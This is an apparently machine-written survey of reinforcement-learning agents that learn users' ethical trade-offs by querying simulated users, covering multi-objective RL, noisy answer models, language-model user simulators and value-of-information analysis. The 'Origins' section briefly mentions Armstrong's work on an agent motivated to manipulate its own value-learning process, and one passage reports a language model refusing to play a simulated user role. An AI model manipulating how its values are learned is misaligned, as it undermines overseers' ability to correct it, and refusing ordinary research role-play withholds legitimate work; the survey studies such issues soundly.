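# Reinforcement-learning agents that ask a simulated user about ethical trade-offs during training

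## What the method does and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. An engineer has to write the rule that produces this number. When the agent's choices affect several human values at once, such as comfort and low pollution, the rule has to set how much of one is worth how much of the other, and the engineer often has no good basis for choosing that trade-off.

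An alternative is to leave the trade-off unspecified and let the agent ask a user about it during training. Training can require thousands of answers, so researchers commonly replace the person with a program, called a simulated user. The simulated user answers according to priorities that its designer wrote into it. These priorities are called hidden values because the agent cannot see them and has to infer them from the answers.

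### States, actions and value estimates

In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023) trained agents to manage energy for buildings on a shared local grid. The state is what an agent observes at a given moment. In their simulator, it consists of eleven numbers, such as the charge in the building's battery and the energy available on the local grid. An action is a choice the agent can make in that state. Here, each action is six numbers that control how the agent uses the battery, the local grid and the national grid. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each state, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. A trajectory is the record of the states the agent passed through and the actions it took.

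To compare actions the agent keeps a value estimate, Q(s,a): the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a review of the field, describe the standard way to learn these estimates, Q-learning. After each action the agent corrects the old estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

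Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. For example, with an old estimate of 3, a reward of 1, a best next estimate of 4, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bracket comes to 4.6 and the estimate rises to 3.16. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network computes the estimates.

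### Several values at once

An agent whose reward is a single number cannot distinguish an action that balances two moral values from one that sacrifices one for the other. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, a chapter of Rémy Chaput's doctoral thesis, gives the example of three actions that all have an estimate of 0.5. Measured separately on two values, they might score [0.5, 0.5], [1, 0] and [0, 1]. An agent that knows only the average has no basis for choosing among them, and nobody learns that there was a choice to make.

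Multi-objective reinforcement learning treats each value as a separate objective, meaning a reward the agent can measure. The agent receives a reward vector, which is a list with one reward per objective, and its value estimates are lists too. The approach is well established in machine ethics. Among the papers that Vishwanath and colleagues sorted by type of reinforcement learning, thirteen use it and fourteen use ordinary methods such as deep Q-learning.

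In his talk *Apprentissage de décisions alignées sur des valeurs humaines* (learning decisions that fit human values), Chaput (2025) shows such estimates for three actions in one state. The two right-hand columns give each row's total under two different sets of weights, which determine how much each objective counts.

| Action | Well-being | Equity | Ecology | Affordability | Equal weights (0.25 each) | Weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
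|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.375 | 3.3 |
| a2 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.375 | 2.1 |
| a3 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.375 | 3.7 |

Action a1 dominates a2 because it matches a2 on ecology and affordability and scores higher on the other two objectives, so nobody who cares about these four values has a reason to pick a2. Both a1 and a3 are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. With equal weights, they tie at 3.375. If the estimates are already right, breaking the tie requires a judgement about the values, not more data about the energy grid. Doubling the weight of well-being relative to the others puts a3 ahead, 3.7 to 3.3.

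Subtracting one row from the other shows that action a3 has the higher weighted score whenever twice the weight of well-being exceeds the combined weights of equity and ecology. Both actions score 3 on affordability, so its weight doesn't affect the comparison, and a question about it would not help choose between them.

Chaput and colleagues call a situation a dilemma only when no available action is acceptable on every objective, so a conflict of this kind may not be a dilemma. A user who accepts scores of 3 or higher on each value would accept a1, and the agent could act without asking. A user who requires at least 4 for well-being and 3 for ecology would reject all three actions, which makes the situation a dilemma.

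The same vocabulary applies to whole policies, whose long-run returns are also vectors. A weighted sum of these returns can never select some Pareto-optimal policies. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, illustrate this with a delivery firm that must keep both of its clients, and so cares about whichever client gets fewer deliveries. Suppose three schedules yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The firm wants the third, which is Pareto-optimal, but no weights will select it. If the weights sum to 1, the third schedule always scores 4, while at least one of the others scores 5 or more. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore favour non-linear formulas, which they consider a truer picture of what people want, although these require harder algorithms. Such a formula has to apply to the accumulated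 totals, because each single delivery goes to only one client and leaves the other with zero.

### Why ask instead of fixing the weights

Chaput and colleagues doubt that users can write down the weights before training starts, which would be the simplest design. A user would have to foresee every situation and state priorities for each, a task they call "daunting" at best. Priorities also change. Someone who cannot stand the cold may put well-being ahead of ecology in winter and reverse the order in summer. Deschamps's 2026 doctoral thesis addresses the related problem of an agent that must keep adapting as its user's preferences change.

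They also point out that behaviour does not change smoothly with the weights. In the table, if the other three weights stay equal, raising the weight of well-being from 0.24 to 0.26 flips the choice from a1 to a3, but raising it further to 0.9 changes nothing. The scales also matter. If the engineer had recorded ecology on a scale twice as long, equal weights would have favoured a1 by 4.25 to 4. A user who answers "a quarter each" has therefore said rather little about their preferences until somebody explains the scales.

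Chaput reports that people who tried the energy system struggled to set a target level for each value in the abstract, and that one of them proposed inferring the levels from choices. Choosing between two concrete actions looks easier than producing four numbers, but the choices may not be sincere. Chaput warns that people often lie to themselves about ethics.

The agent can postpone the choice of weights by learning a set of policies, each best for some weighting, and letting a person pick one at the end. This suits cases where the weights are unknown or likely to change. But Vamplew and colleagues note that most algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and that most work considers no more than four. The person also still has to choose from the set, which is hard even to plot when there are more than three objectives. Asking the user questions during training can steer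 the search towards the policies the user cares about.

### The training loop

In the energy example the full loop runs as follows.

1. The agent acts and updates its value estimates from the reward vectors it receives.
2. It reaches a state in which the estimates conflict, with a1 and a3 both in play and neither dominating.
3. It puts a query to the user: a1 or a3? A query is one question, and it uses up part of the query budget, the number of questions the agent may ask during training.
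4. The user answers. A simulated user with hidden weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 computes 3.3 and 3.7 and returns a3.
5. The agent revises its picture of the user's values.
6. Training continues under the revised picture, which may take the agent into states where new conflicts appear.

Step 5 can be worked out exactly in this small case. If the agent began by treating every combination of weights as equally probable, its average for each weight was 0.25. If it also treats the answer as free of error, it rules out every combination in which a1 would have won. The revised probabilities of the combinations are the agent's posterior. Under the posterior, the average weight of well-being rises to about 0.42, equity and ecology fall to about 0.17 each, and affordability stays at 0.25. With these averages, a3 scores 3.75 and a1 scores 3.25, which settles this choice. The answer also shifts the agent's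 expectations for every other state in which well-being competes with equity or ecology.

Working systems depart from this outline, most often at step 2. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated robots that first explore without a task to gather varied behaviour. At regular intervals, the system then shows each simulated user, or "teacher", pairs of short trajectory segments and records which segment in each pair the teacher prefers. It fits a reward model to the answers and recomputes the rewards for all stored experience, so that the agent doesn't keep learning from rewards that newer answers have contradicted. Training then resumes. The system draws the pairs at random from the early exploration and has no step for detecting a conflict.

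Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, also ask at fixed intervals, but about pairs of trajectories from the agent's ongoing training, so that the answers reflect what the agent currently does. A fixed schedule is easy to build, but it includes queries about pairs that raise no ethical question, which matters much more when a person answers than when a program does.

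### The simulated user and the agent's answer model

The simulated user has hidden values and a procedure for answering questions based on them. The agent has a separate answer model, which is its assumption about that procedure. It needs this model to infer the user's values from the answers.

The usual answer model is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that a user with scores u(a1) and u(a3) prefers a3:

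P(a3 over a1) = exp(u(a3)) / [exp(u(a3)) + exp(u(a1))]

For scores of 3.7 and 3.3, this probability is about 0.60. But the simulated user above always picks the action with the higher score. An agent that assumes Bradley-Terry predicts that the user will pick a3 about six times in ten. If it asks ten times and gets a3 every time, it will infer that the gap between the scores is wider than 0.4 and increase the weight of well-being, unless the designer also lets it estimate how noisy the answers are. The agent would still choose correctly between a1 and a3, but it could choose wrongly in another state where the size of the weight matters.

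Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues specify the simulated people separately from the model the agent uses to interpret their reports. Each simulated person has fixed weights over a true reward vector that the agent never sees, and can report indifference between two trajectories. The agent interprets the reports using a Bradley-Terry model.

People can depart further from the model by declining to choose. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let people comparing two options reply that the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Someone who states a preference only when one option dominates would call a1 and a3 incomparable. Such replies are commonly discarded as confusion. Drago and colleagues argue that they are informative because they show where the objectives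 conflict, which seems right for ethical questions in particular. But they also prove that with two or more objectives, no answer model that treats the four replies sensibly gives a convex fitting problem, so the fit loses its usual guarantee of reaching the best solution.

### Two reasons to simulate

Some researchers test a method intended for people on a simulated user, because they know the simulated user's hidden values and can score the agent against them. This is impossible with a person whose values nobody has written down. Adikari and colleagues use simulated users for most of their experiments, then run a small trial in which they act as the teachers themselves, each answering 200 queries in under half an hour. Their standard simulated run on one of the robots uses 3,900 queries per teacher. A person working at the same pace would need up to ten hours to answer that many, and each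 experiment includes five repetitions.

In other work, the simulated user supplies the training signal itself, so the agent learns only from a program. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trains conversational agents this way because conversations with people are costly, hard to reproduce and hard to collect in the numbers that reinforcement learning needs. The paper also tests one fixed agent on a benchmark where it completes tasks with software tools while talking to a user. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users, but 82.4 to 84.4% of the time when three leading commercial language models played the user. Simulators trained specifically to imitate users came within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with real users. These results show that a fluent simulator can be much easier for an agent to deal with than a person, but the tasks involve no ethical trade-offs, so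 the results don't directly measure how simulated users answer moral questions.

When researchers test the method with an unrealistic simulated user, they misjudge how well it works, but a later trial with people can correct this. The agent itself learns the user's errors if the simulated user provides the training signal, and it carries them into deployment.

### Origins

Concern about agents that learn values by asking predates most of the systems that do this. Stuart Armstrong's post *cake or death* (2012) described a problem that arises when such an agent can predict how its own behaviour will change its values, and his paper *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) set out when this gives the agent a motive to manipulate the learning process. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016), David Abel, James MacGlashan and Michael Littman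 treated asking as one of the actions an agent can choose. MORAL, a 2022 system by Markus Peschl and colleagues, asked a user how to combine rewards learned from demonstrations. QSOM-MORL, introduced by Chaput and colleagues in 2023, presented the user with dilemmas involving objectives that its designers had supplied. By 2026, Adikari and colleagues and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had developed agents that learned the objectives themselves from the answers.

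## Building the simulated user

Simulated users range from rules that add up scores to language models trained on millions of human messages. The more elaborate ones behave more like people, but they need more computation, and the right answer to a query is harder to determine.

### A fixed rule

The simplest simulated user scores each behaviour by its hidden values and picks the one with the higher score, as the user in the energy example does. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) applies the same rule to behaviour over time, in a set of standard tests for agents that learn from comparisons. The tests use simulated robots that walk or handle objects. The basic user, called the "oracle", receives two clips of 25 or 50 time steps, adds up the true reward in each, and prefers the clip with the larger sum. The tests of MORAL also relied on scripted answers.

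To write such a rule, the designer needs a reward for each objective, a formula that combines them, and a way to handle ties. The formula can be a weighted sum, but to simulate the delivery firm that cares about its worse-served client, the rule would compare clips by the smaller of the two clients' totals. Ties are easy to overlook. The B-Pref oracle breaks them in favor of the second clip, which rarely matters for robots with continuous rewards. But if an objective counts people helped, exact ties will be common, and the agent will learn from arbitrary answers.

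Computing each answer takes only a few additions. Lee and colleagues score an agent by dividing its average true return by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward. A score of 1 means that the agent that learned from answers performed as well as the one trained on the true reward.

The designer assumes that the person being simulated notices the reward at every time step, adds up the rewards without error and never changes their mind.

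### A noisy answerer

The usual way to add errors is the Bradley-Terry formula with one extra number, β, which sets how reliably the user picks the better option:

P(a3 over a1) = exp(β · u(a3)) / [exp(β · u(a3)) + exp(β · u(a1))]

The probability of each answer depends only on the gap between the two scores, which is 0.4 for a1 and a3. With β = 1, the user picks a3 with probability 0.60, as before, so about 40 answers in 100 are wrong. With β = 10, the probability is 0.98 and about 2 in 100 are wrong. At β = 0 the user picks either option with equal probability, and as β grows its answers approach those of the fixed rule.

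β multiplies the gap, so its effect depends on how large the gaps are. Suppose one behaviour earns 0.4 more than another at each of 50 time steps. The gap is then 20, and a user with β = 1 almost never errs. Readers therefore need both β and the typical gap to judge how noisy a paper's simulated user is.

The formula takes no more compute than the fixed rule, and the only extra value it needs is β. It assumes that people make mistakes when the options are close, seldom make them when one is clearly better, and have no bias towards either option. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) applies it outside robotics, to simulate an expert who compares items of socio-economic data.

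Lee and colleagues built five imperfect users by changing one setting of the oracle at a time.

| User | Departure from the oracle | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Answers with Bradley-Terry probabilities | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Flips the correct answer at random | 10% of answers |
| Short-sighted | Counts each step less the further it lies from the end of the clip | Factor of 0.9 per step |
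| Skip | Gives no answer if both clips score below a threshold | A tenth of what the current policy earns, on average, in a clip of that length |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal if their totals differ by less than a threshold | Same threshold |

In the short-sighted setting, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step carries less than 1%. This simulated user would penalize an agent only lightly for leaving a building cold all morning if the agent heated it just before the clip ended.

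The skip rule makes sense for a robot that can't walk yet, because neither clip shows anything worth ranking. It fits ethical questions badly, because every option in a dilemma is poor on something the user cares about. Both totals may well fall below the threshold, and the agent would then get no answer in the cases where it most needs one.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on robot learning, describes the stochastic user as unbiased but noisy on close comparisons, whereas the mistake user answers easy and hard comparisons wrongly at the same rate. When the gap between the two options is 0.4, the stochastic user errs 40% of the time and the mistake user 10%. When the gap is 4, the stochastic user's error rate falls to 2%, while the mistake user's stays at 10%.

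Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods against these users. Both learned fairly well from the oracle, skip and equal users but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake users. On a hard task, a four-legged walker, the skip and equal users led to better results than the oracle, whose answers were perfect. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite the damage from a 10% error rate as the reason for their method, which tries to detect and discard wrong answers.

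Researchers were still using these simulated users in 2025 and 2026. *Residual Reward Models* tests with the stochastic user and with flip rates of 10% and 15%. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five to yes-or-no verdicts on single clips, and changes the skip rule so that answers go missing at random rather than because the behaviour was poor. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates users with different hidden values and applies all five distortions to every query. This is probably closer to a real person than applying one distortion at a time, but it makes it harder to tell which distortion caused a failure.

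### A cognitive model of people

A designer can also start from a psychological theory of how people choose, instead of adding errors to a perfect chooser. Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) did this in *Cognitive Models as Simulators* with the Ultimatum Game, a standard experiment on fairness. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. People mostly offer about half, almost always accept an even split, and often reject offers below 30% of the sum.

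To decide whether to accept an offer, the modelled responder samples possible outcomes, favouring those with large gains or losses, and then corrects for this bias. It accepts if it estimates that the offer is worth more than it expected. A bad mood increases the responder's loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, and a good mood reduces it. The sampling itself makes the responder inconsistent, so the designer doesn't have to add noise separately.

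The learning agent was the proposer. It chose among eleven offers, from nothing to the whole sum in steps of 10%, and learned by Thompson sampling:

1. For each offer, the agent keeps a count of acceptances, S, and of rejections, F.
2. Before each round, it draws a guess at each offer's acceptance rate from a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution. This distribution is flat at first and narrows around the observed rate as the counts grow.
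3. It multiplies each guess by the utility of the money it would keep, and makes the offer with the highest product.
4. It adds one to S or F for that offer, depending on the response.

Nobandegani and colleagues ran ten such agents. In runs of 10,000 rounds with a responder in a neutral mood, the agents settled on offering 50%. In runs of 100,000 rounds, they settled on 60% for a responder in a bad mood and 40% for one in a good mood.

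The agents learned to make fair offers by maximising their own expected share, with no reward for fairness. If utility is roughly proportional to money, an even split that the responder always accepts is worth 50 to the agent, and a 40% offer is worth 60 times its acceptance rate. The agent therefore prefers the even split only if the responder rejects more than one in six 40% offers. By the same arithmetic, an agent that settles on offering 60% must be facing a responder who rejects more than one in five even splits. An experiment could check whether people reject offers at these rates, but the agents in this study trained only with the simulated user.

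The mood result also shows a risk in using acceptance as the training signal. An agent that offers less to a cheerful person has learned how little that person will accept, not what the person thinks is fair. If the goal is to learn values, the designer should ask the modelled person for a judgement the agent cannot profit from.

A cognitive model takes little compute to run but a lot of research to establish. This one needs a utility function, an expectation, a sample size and a degree of loss aversion, and it draws on decades of experiments with one game. A designer simulating how people trade off warmth against pollution would have much less research to build on.

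### A language model

A language model can answer questions that no formula covers, including open questions asked in ordinary sentences. In the simplest version, the designer writes a profile, such as a person who is reluctant to share information, and instructs a general-purpose model to reply as that person. Setup takes an afternoon, and each answer then takes one model call, but this approach assumes that a model trained as a helpful assistant can stop behaving like one when it plays the user.

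That assumption often fails. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, note that simulated people are too alike, have different biases from humans, and perform some tasks better than people do. To address these faults, they trained a model called Ditto specifically to simulate people. After each attempt, a second model writes a critique, Ditto tries again with the critique in view, and training uses both attempts. Ditto's average score on ten simulation tasks was 36% higher than the untrained model's. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the simulator worse at keeping secrets, while training with critiques preserved this ability better. This matters when the simulated user's values are meant to be hidden, because the agent's task becomes trivial if the user reveals its priorities unprompted.

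For MIMESIS, published in October 2026, Phan and colleagues trained two open-weight models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, in three stages each.

The model learned to imitate users by predicting the next human message in conversations between people and AI assistants. This stage used 21.2 million examples from 62 collections and took nearly five days on 32 A100 processors.

**Learning the reasons.** Conversation logs don't record why people wrote what they did, so the second stage used 2,155 conversations in which people had reported their reasons for each message and their reactions to the replies. The model learned to write a private thought before each public message. This stage took 45 minutes on eight processors. On a test that requires imitating students' mistakes in mathematics, the original 9-billion-parameter model scored 60.7. Training on messages alone cut this to 25.7, because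 the model had largely stopped reasoning before it answered, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 36.0. With the reported thoughts included, the final model scored 63.0.

The simulator's last training stage was reinforcement learning on 24 tasks at once. Twenty-three came from an expanded version of SOUL, a benchmark that Sun and colleagues introduced with ten tasks. Phan and colleagues built the other from customer-support scenarios and 13 difficult user behaviours they found in the annotated conversations. The most common, at 40.7% of the labelled instances, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated. Others included adding requirements late, refusing to clarify and contradicting an earlier statement. Phan and colleagues assigned no special behaviour in a third of the scenarios, so that the simulator would not become difficult by default.

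A judge model scored each practice conversation on four points: whether the assigned behaviour appeared (e), whether it came at a sensible moment (p), whether it sounded natural (n), and whether the simulator stayed consistent with the facts of the scenario (c). The reward was

r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

and the simulator lost half of it for announcing the behaviour instead of acting it out. Early in training, 41% of the larger model's conversations contained such announcements, and the problem largely disappeared within 50 training steps. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a conversation that contradicts the scenario completely can still earn 0.9. That may be tolerable for rehearsing awkward customers. A simulated user who answers ethical questions should stay true to its hidden values above all, so a designer who borrows this formula should raise the last weight considerably.

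The 9-billion-parameter version scored 65.7 on SOUL overall, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 64.9 and GPT-5.5 at 64.1. Its lead was much larger on the conversational tasks, 75.1 against 57.4 for the best of the commercial models, but it trailed them in social simulation and role play. On a test that compares whole conversations with human ones, it matched the human behaviour 94.0% of the time, against 80.6% for Claude Opus 5. A judge model could still tell its conversations from human ones about 89% of the time.

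Phan and colleagues also used MIMESIS to train an agent with the multi-turn method UserRL, then tested the agent with nine other simulated users. It averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 as the user, and scored higher with all nine. Those users were also language models, so the result supports training against MIMESIS but is weak evidence of how the agent would perform with people.

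Two failures in the same paper matter for ethical questions. In a retail scenario, the profile described a private person who shares information only when necessary. The real participant asked why the shop needed a name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave the details at once, while the larger MIMESIS model kept refusing and asked for a transfer. It treated a mild priority as an absolute one, and an agent that learned from these answers would put far too much weight on privacy. In another test, Claude Opus 5 refused to play a user whom the agent was supposed to persuade, and the software recorded each refusal as a reward of zero, as though the agent had failed.

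A language-model user also has no explicit trade-off weights to compare the agent's estimates with. A designer can avoid this problem by having a fixed or noisy rule make the choice and using the language model only to put it into words. The wording may still reveal more or less than the designer intended, so it needs checking against the choice.

### When the user and the answer model share a formula

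If the simulated user answers according to the Bradley-Terry model and the agent assumes that it does, a test can show that the agent estimates the hidden values well when the model is correct, but not whether the model describes how any real person answers.

Physicists and engineers call this mistake an inverse crime. *The inverse crime* defines it as using the same theory, or nearly the same, both to generate test data and to infer the causes of those data. The standard precaution is to generate the data some other way. In electrical impedance tomography, which maps the inside of a body from electrical measurements at its surface, *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* recommends an independent model for the test data, or at least a much finer grid that doesn't simply subdivide the one used for reconstruction.

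Using the same formula for the simulated user and the agent can hide errors in how the agent interprets answers. Suppose the simulated user knows which option is better but flips one answer in ten, and the agent assumes Bradley-Terry with β = 1. In every pair, the agent sees the better option win 90% of the time and infers a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, whether the true gap is 0.4 or 4. With three options, the answers are inconsistent with the formula. If x beats y by 2.2 and y beats z by 2.2, then x should beat z by 4.4 and win 99% of the time, but it still wins only 90%. The agent can learn the order of the options but not the sizes of the gaps, which it needs to work out how much one value counts against another. Had the user also followed Bradley-Terry with β = 1, the agent would have recovered every gap given enough queries, and the designer would not have seen the problem.

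A mismatch between the simulated user and the agent's model of that user isn't always harmful. The agents in B-Pref assumed the Bradley-Terry formula, yet they learned well from the oracle, which doesn't follow it, and often badly from the stochastic user, which does. Wrong answers hurt them more than a wrong formula did. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar check, in which the agent assumed a noisy expert but the simulated expert always chose the option it rated highest. The method still beat its competitors. Both mismatches were mild, because the user answered more consistently than the agent assumed.

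Errors that follow a pattern are a harder test than random ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated users whose mistakes depend on what they are comparing, for example on how similar the two clips look. They used these users to test RIME, a method by Cheng and colleagues designed for random flips. RIME looks for answers that are improbable under its reward model. If the model gives the better clip a 98% chance of winning, a flipped answer has a surprise score of 3.9 (the negative logarithm of 0.02) and a correct one a score of 0.02, so the flip is easy to spot. If the model puts the chance at 50%, both answers score 0.69, so RIME cannot tell them apart and misses mistakes that cluster on close calls.

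The results mostly support this. With 10% of answers wrong, agents scored lower under patterned errors than under random flips in 20 of 24 combinations of task and error pattern. On a simulated running robot with 40% wrong, the agent scored 309 under random flips and 2 when the errors fell on the pairs its reward model predicted with the least confidence. But on a walking robot with 30% wrong, the agent scored higher under that same pattern than under random flips, 498 against 363. Each figure averages only five runs with a wide spread, so small differences are weak evidence. In most settings, methods with no error detection did better than RIME.

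Li and colleagues also used vision-language models as the users. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model answered wrongly 45.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The agent still learned the task because most of the errors were about nearly identical images. Flipping answers at random at the same rate kept the agent from learning. An error rate alone is therefore a poor description of a simulated user.

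As a precaution, designers can vary the simulated user while keeping the agent's model of how the user answers fixed. A reasonable minimum is one user that answers as the model assumes, one that flips answers at random, and one whose errors cluster on particular kinds of query. If the agent's estimate of the hidden values is accurate only with the first user, the result depends on the user matching the model.

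### What to record

Another researcher can't repeat or judge an experiment without knowing how the simulated user worked. The table shows one way to record this for the energy example.

| Choice | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Hidden values | Weighted sum; 0.4 for well-being, 0.2 each for equity, ecology and affordability; scores not rescaled |
| Noise | Bradley-Terry with β = 10; typical gap 0.4, so about 2% of answers wrong |
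| Refusals | No answer if both options score below 2 on well-being; the query still counts against the budget |
| Consistency over time | Weights fixed; a repeated query gets a fresh random error |
| What the user can see | The four scores of each option, but not the weather forecast or the battery level |

The entry on refusals should record whether unanswered queries count against the agent's query budget, because if they don't, the agent can keep asking until it gets an answer. If a language model simulates the user, the entry should also distinguish cases where the simulated user declines to choose from cases where the model refuses to play the role, and include what the agent receives in each case.

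Consistency depends on whether the simulated user repeats its errors and whether its rule for answering changes during training. If a user flips each answer independently with a 10% chance, the agent can ask three times and take the majority, which cuts the error rate to 2.8%. A person who misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it again, in which case asking three times wastes two queries. The answering rule changes in B-Pref because its thresholds rise as the agent improves. Suppose an average episode of 1,000 steps earns 400 early in training and 800 later. For clips of 50 steps, the threshold for calling two clips equal rises from 2 to 4, so a pair that differs by 3 gets a clear preference early on and a tie later. The user's hidden values haven't changed, but an agent that stores both answers has conflicting evidence about them.

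Programs differ most from people on the last entry. The B-Pref oracle reads the true reward at every step, including anything a video would not show. In one task used by Li and colleagues, a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, which sometimes hides the ball almost completely. They note that a vision-language model may miss the ball, just as a person might. For an ethical query, the equivalent is a harm outside the frame, such as pollution that reaches people who never appear in the clip. A simulated user that scores this harm will teach the agent to avoid it, which a person watching the same clip would not do.

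## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

Because people can answer far fewer questions than a program can, designers penalize the agent for each question or limit how many it can ask. The agent can then treat asking as one more action. Asking brings an immediate penalty or uses up part of the limit, and it helps only if the answer changes what the agent does later.

### The user's values as a hidden state

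Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the agent sees the whole state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, drops this assumption. It has seven parts:

- S, the possible states, including facts the agent cannot see
- A, the actions
- T(s,a,s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- R, the reward
- γ, the discount
- Ω, the observations the agent can receive
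- O(ω | s′,a), the probability of observation ω when action a has led to s′

The agent keeps a belief b, which gives each state a probability. After each action and observation it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(ω | s′,a) · Σ T(s,a,s′) · b(s)

The sum runs over the earlier states s, and the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To value a plan, it calculates the reward the plan would bring from each possible state, then averages these rewards, weighting each by the probability the belief gives that state.

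In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) treat the user's values as a hidden part of the state. The reward function is fixed and covers every set of values the user might have, while the agent uses the user's answers to update its belief about which set applies. An answer brings no direct reward and is valuable only for the better choices it makes possible, so the agent can compare asking with acting on a single scale.

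The penalty for causing harm also limits how the agent gathers information. Abel and colleagues note that it would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical, because the possible harm would outweigh the value of the information. This protection depends on the designer setting a large enough penalty for the harm.

No algorithm can exactly solve every POMDP with an unlimited horizon, and even problems with limited horizons quickly become intractable. Abel and colleagues therefore used two problems small enough to solve by hand: Armstrong's Cake or Death and their own Burning Room.

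### The Burning Room

A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The object could be a can of soda or a beloved pet, and the robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot. If there is a fire, the short route destroys the robot with probability 0.7. The long route avoids the flames but is slower, so the object burns with probability 0.05. The robot can also ask which one the person cares about more, and the answer is always true.

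| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Object delivered by the short route | 10 |
| Object delivered by the long route | 6 |
| Object destroyed | −10 |
| Robot destroyed, user prefers the object | −5 |
| Robot destroyed, user prefers the robot | −20 |
| Question asked | −0.5 |

Without a fire, the short route always earns 10, so the robot has no need to ask. With a fire, Abel and colleagues value the long route at 5.7. They value the short route at −11 if the user prefers the robot and 6.5 if the user prefers the object. A robot that asks takes the short route if the user answers "object" and the long route if the user answers "robot".

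Let p be the probability that the user prefers the object. Without discounting, the three plans are worth:

- Ask first: −0.5 + 6.5p + 5.7(1 − p) = 5.2 + 0.8p
- Long route: 5.7
- Short route: 6.5p − 11(1 − p) = 17.5p − 11

Asking beats the long route only if p exceeds 0.625, and it beats the short route only if p is below about 0.97. At even odds, asking loses narrowly to the long route, 5.6 to 5.7. Abel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire. They don't state a value of p for this problem, so their advice holds only for some beliefs. Discounting further weakens the case for asking, because a robot that asks acts one step later. If γ is below about 0.954, asking doesn't beat the long route for any value of p.

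The reason is clearer from the value of information, which is how much the agent would gain from a free answer. At even odds, a free answer would raise the robot's expected reward by 0.4, from 5.7 to 6.1, but asking reduces the reward by 0.5.

The value of information peaks at about 0.76, when the robot is already 95% sure of the user's preference, and is only about half as large at even odds, where the robot is least certain. Up to p = 0.954, a robot that couldn't ask would take the long route, so an answer helps only if it is "object", and the value of information is 0.8p. Beyond that point, the robot would take the short route, and an answer protects it from a serious mistake that becomes less likely as p rises.

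Errors in the answers can make a question worthless. Suppose the simulated user flips one answer in ten. If p starts at 0.5, the answer "object" raises it to 0.9, at which the short route is worth 4.75. The robot should still take the long route, as it would have without asking.

### How the assumed numbers change the advice

The published values do not all follow from the reward table. The −11 is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 20, which assumes that a burnt robot delivers nothing, but the 6.5 is 10 − 0.7 × 5, which assumes that it still delivers the object. The long route's 5.7 is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the penalty for a lost object. Including the 5% chance of −10 lowers the value to 5.2.

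The table below compares the published figures with two consistent versions. Both add up all the rewards that apply to an outcome, which is necessary to get the figure of 6.5.

| | Published values | Burnt robot still delivers | Burnt robot delivers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route | 5.7 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Short route, user prefers the robot | −11 | −4 | −11 |
| Short route, user prefers the object | 6.5 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
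| Asking at even odds | 5.6 | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| Most a question is worth at even odds | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Asking is the best plan when | 0.625 < p < 0.97 | 0.385 < p < 0.946 | never |

If a burnt robot still delivers the object, asking is better at even odds (5.35 versus 5.2). If it delivers nothing, the long route is better for both kinds of user, so the answer can't change what the robot should do and asking is never worthwhile. The last column assumes that the object survives when the robot burns. If the object burns too, the short route is even worse.

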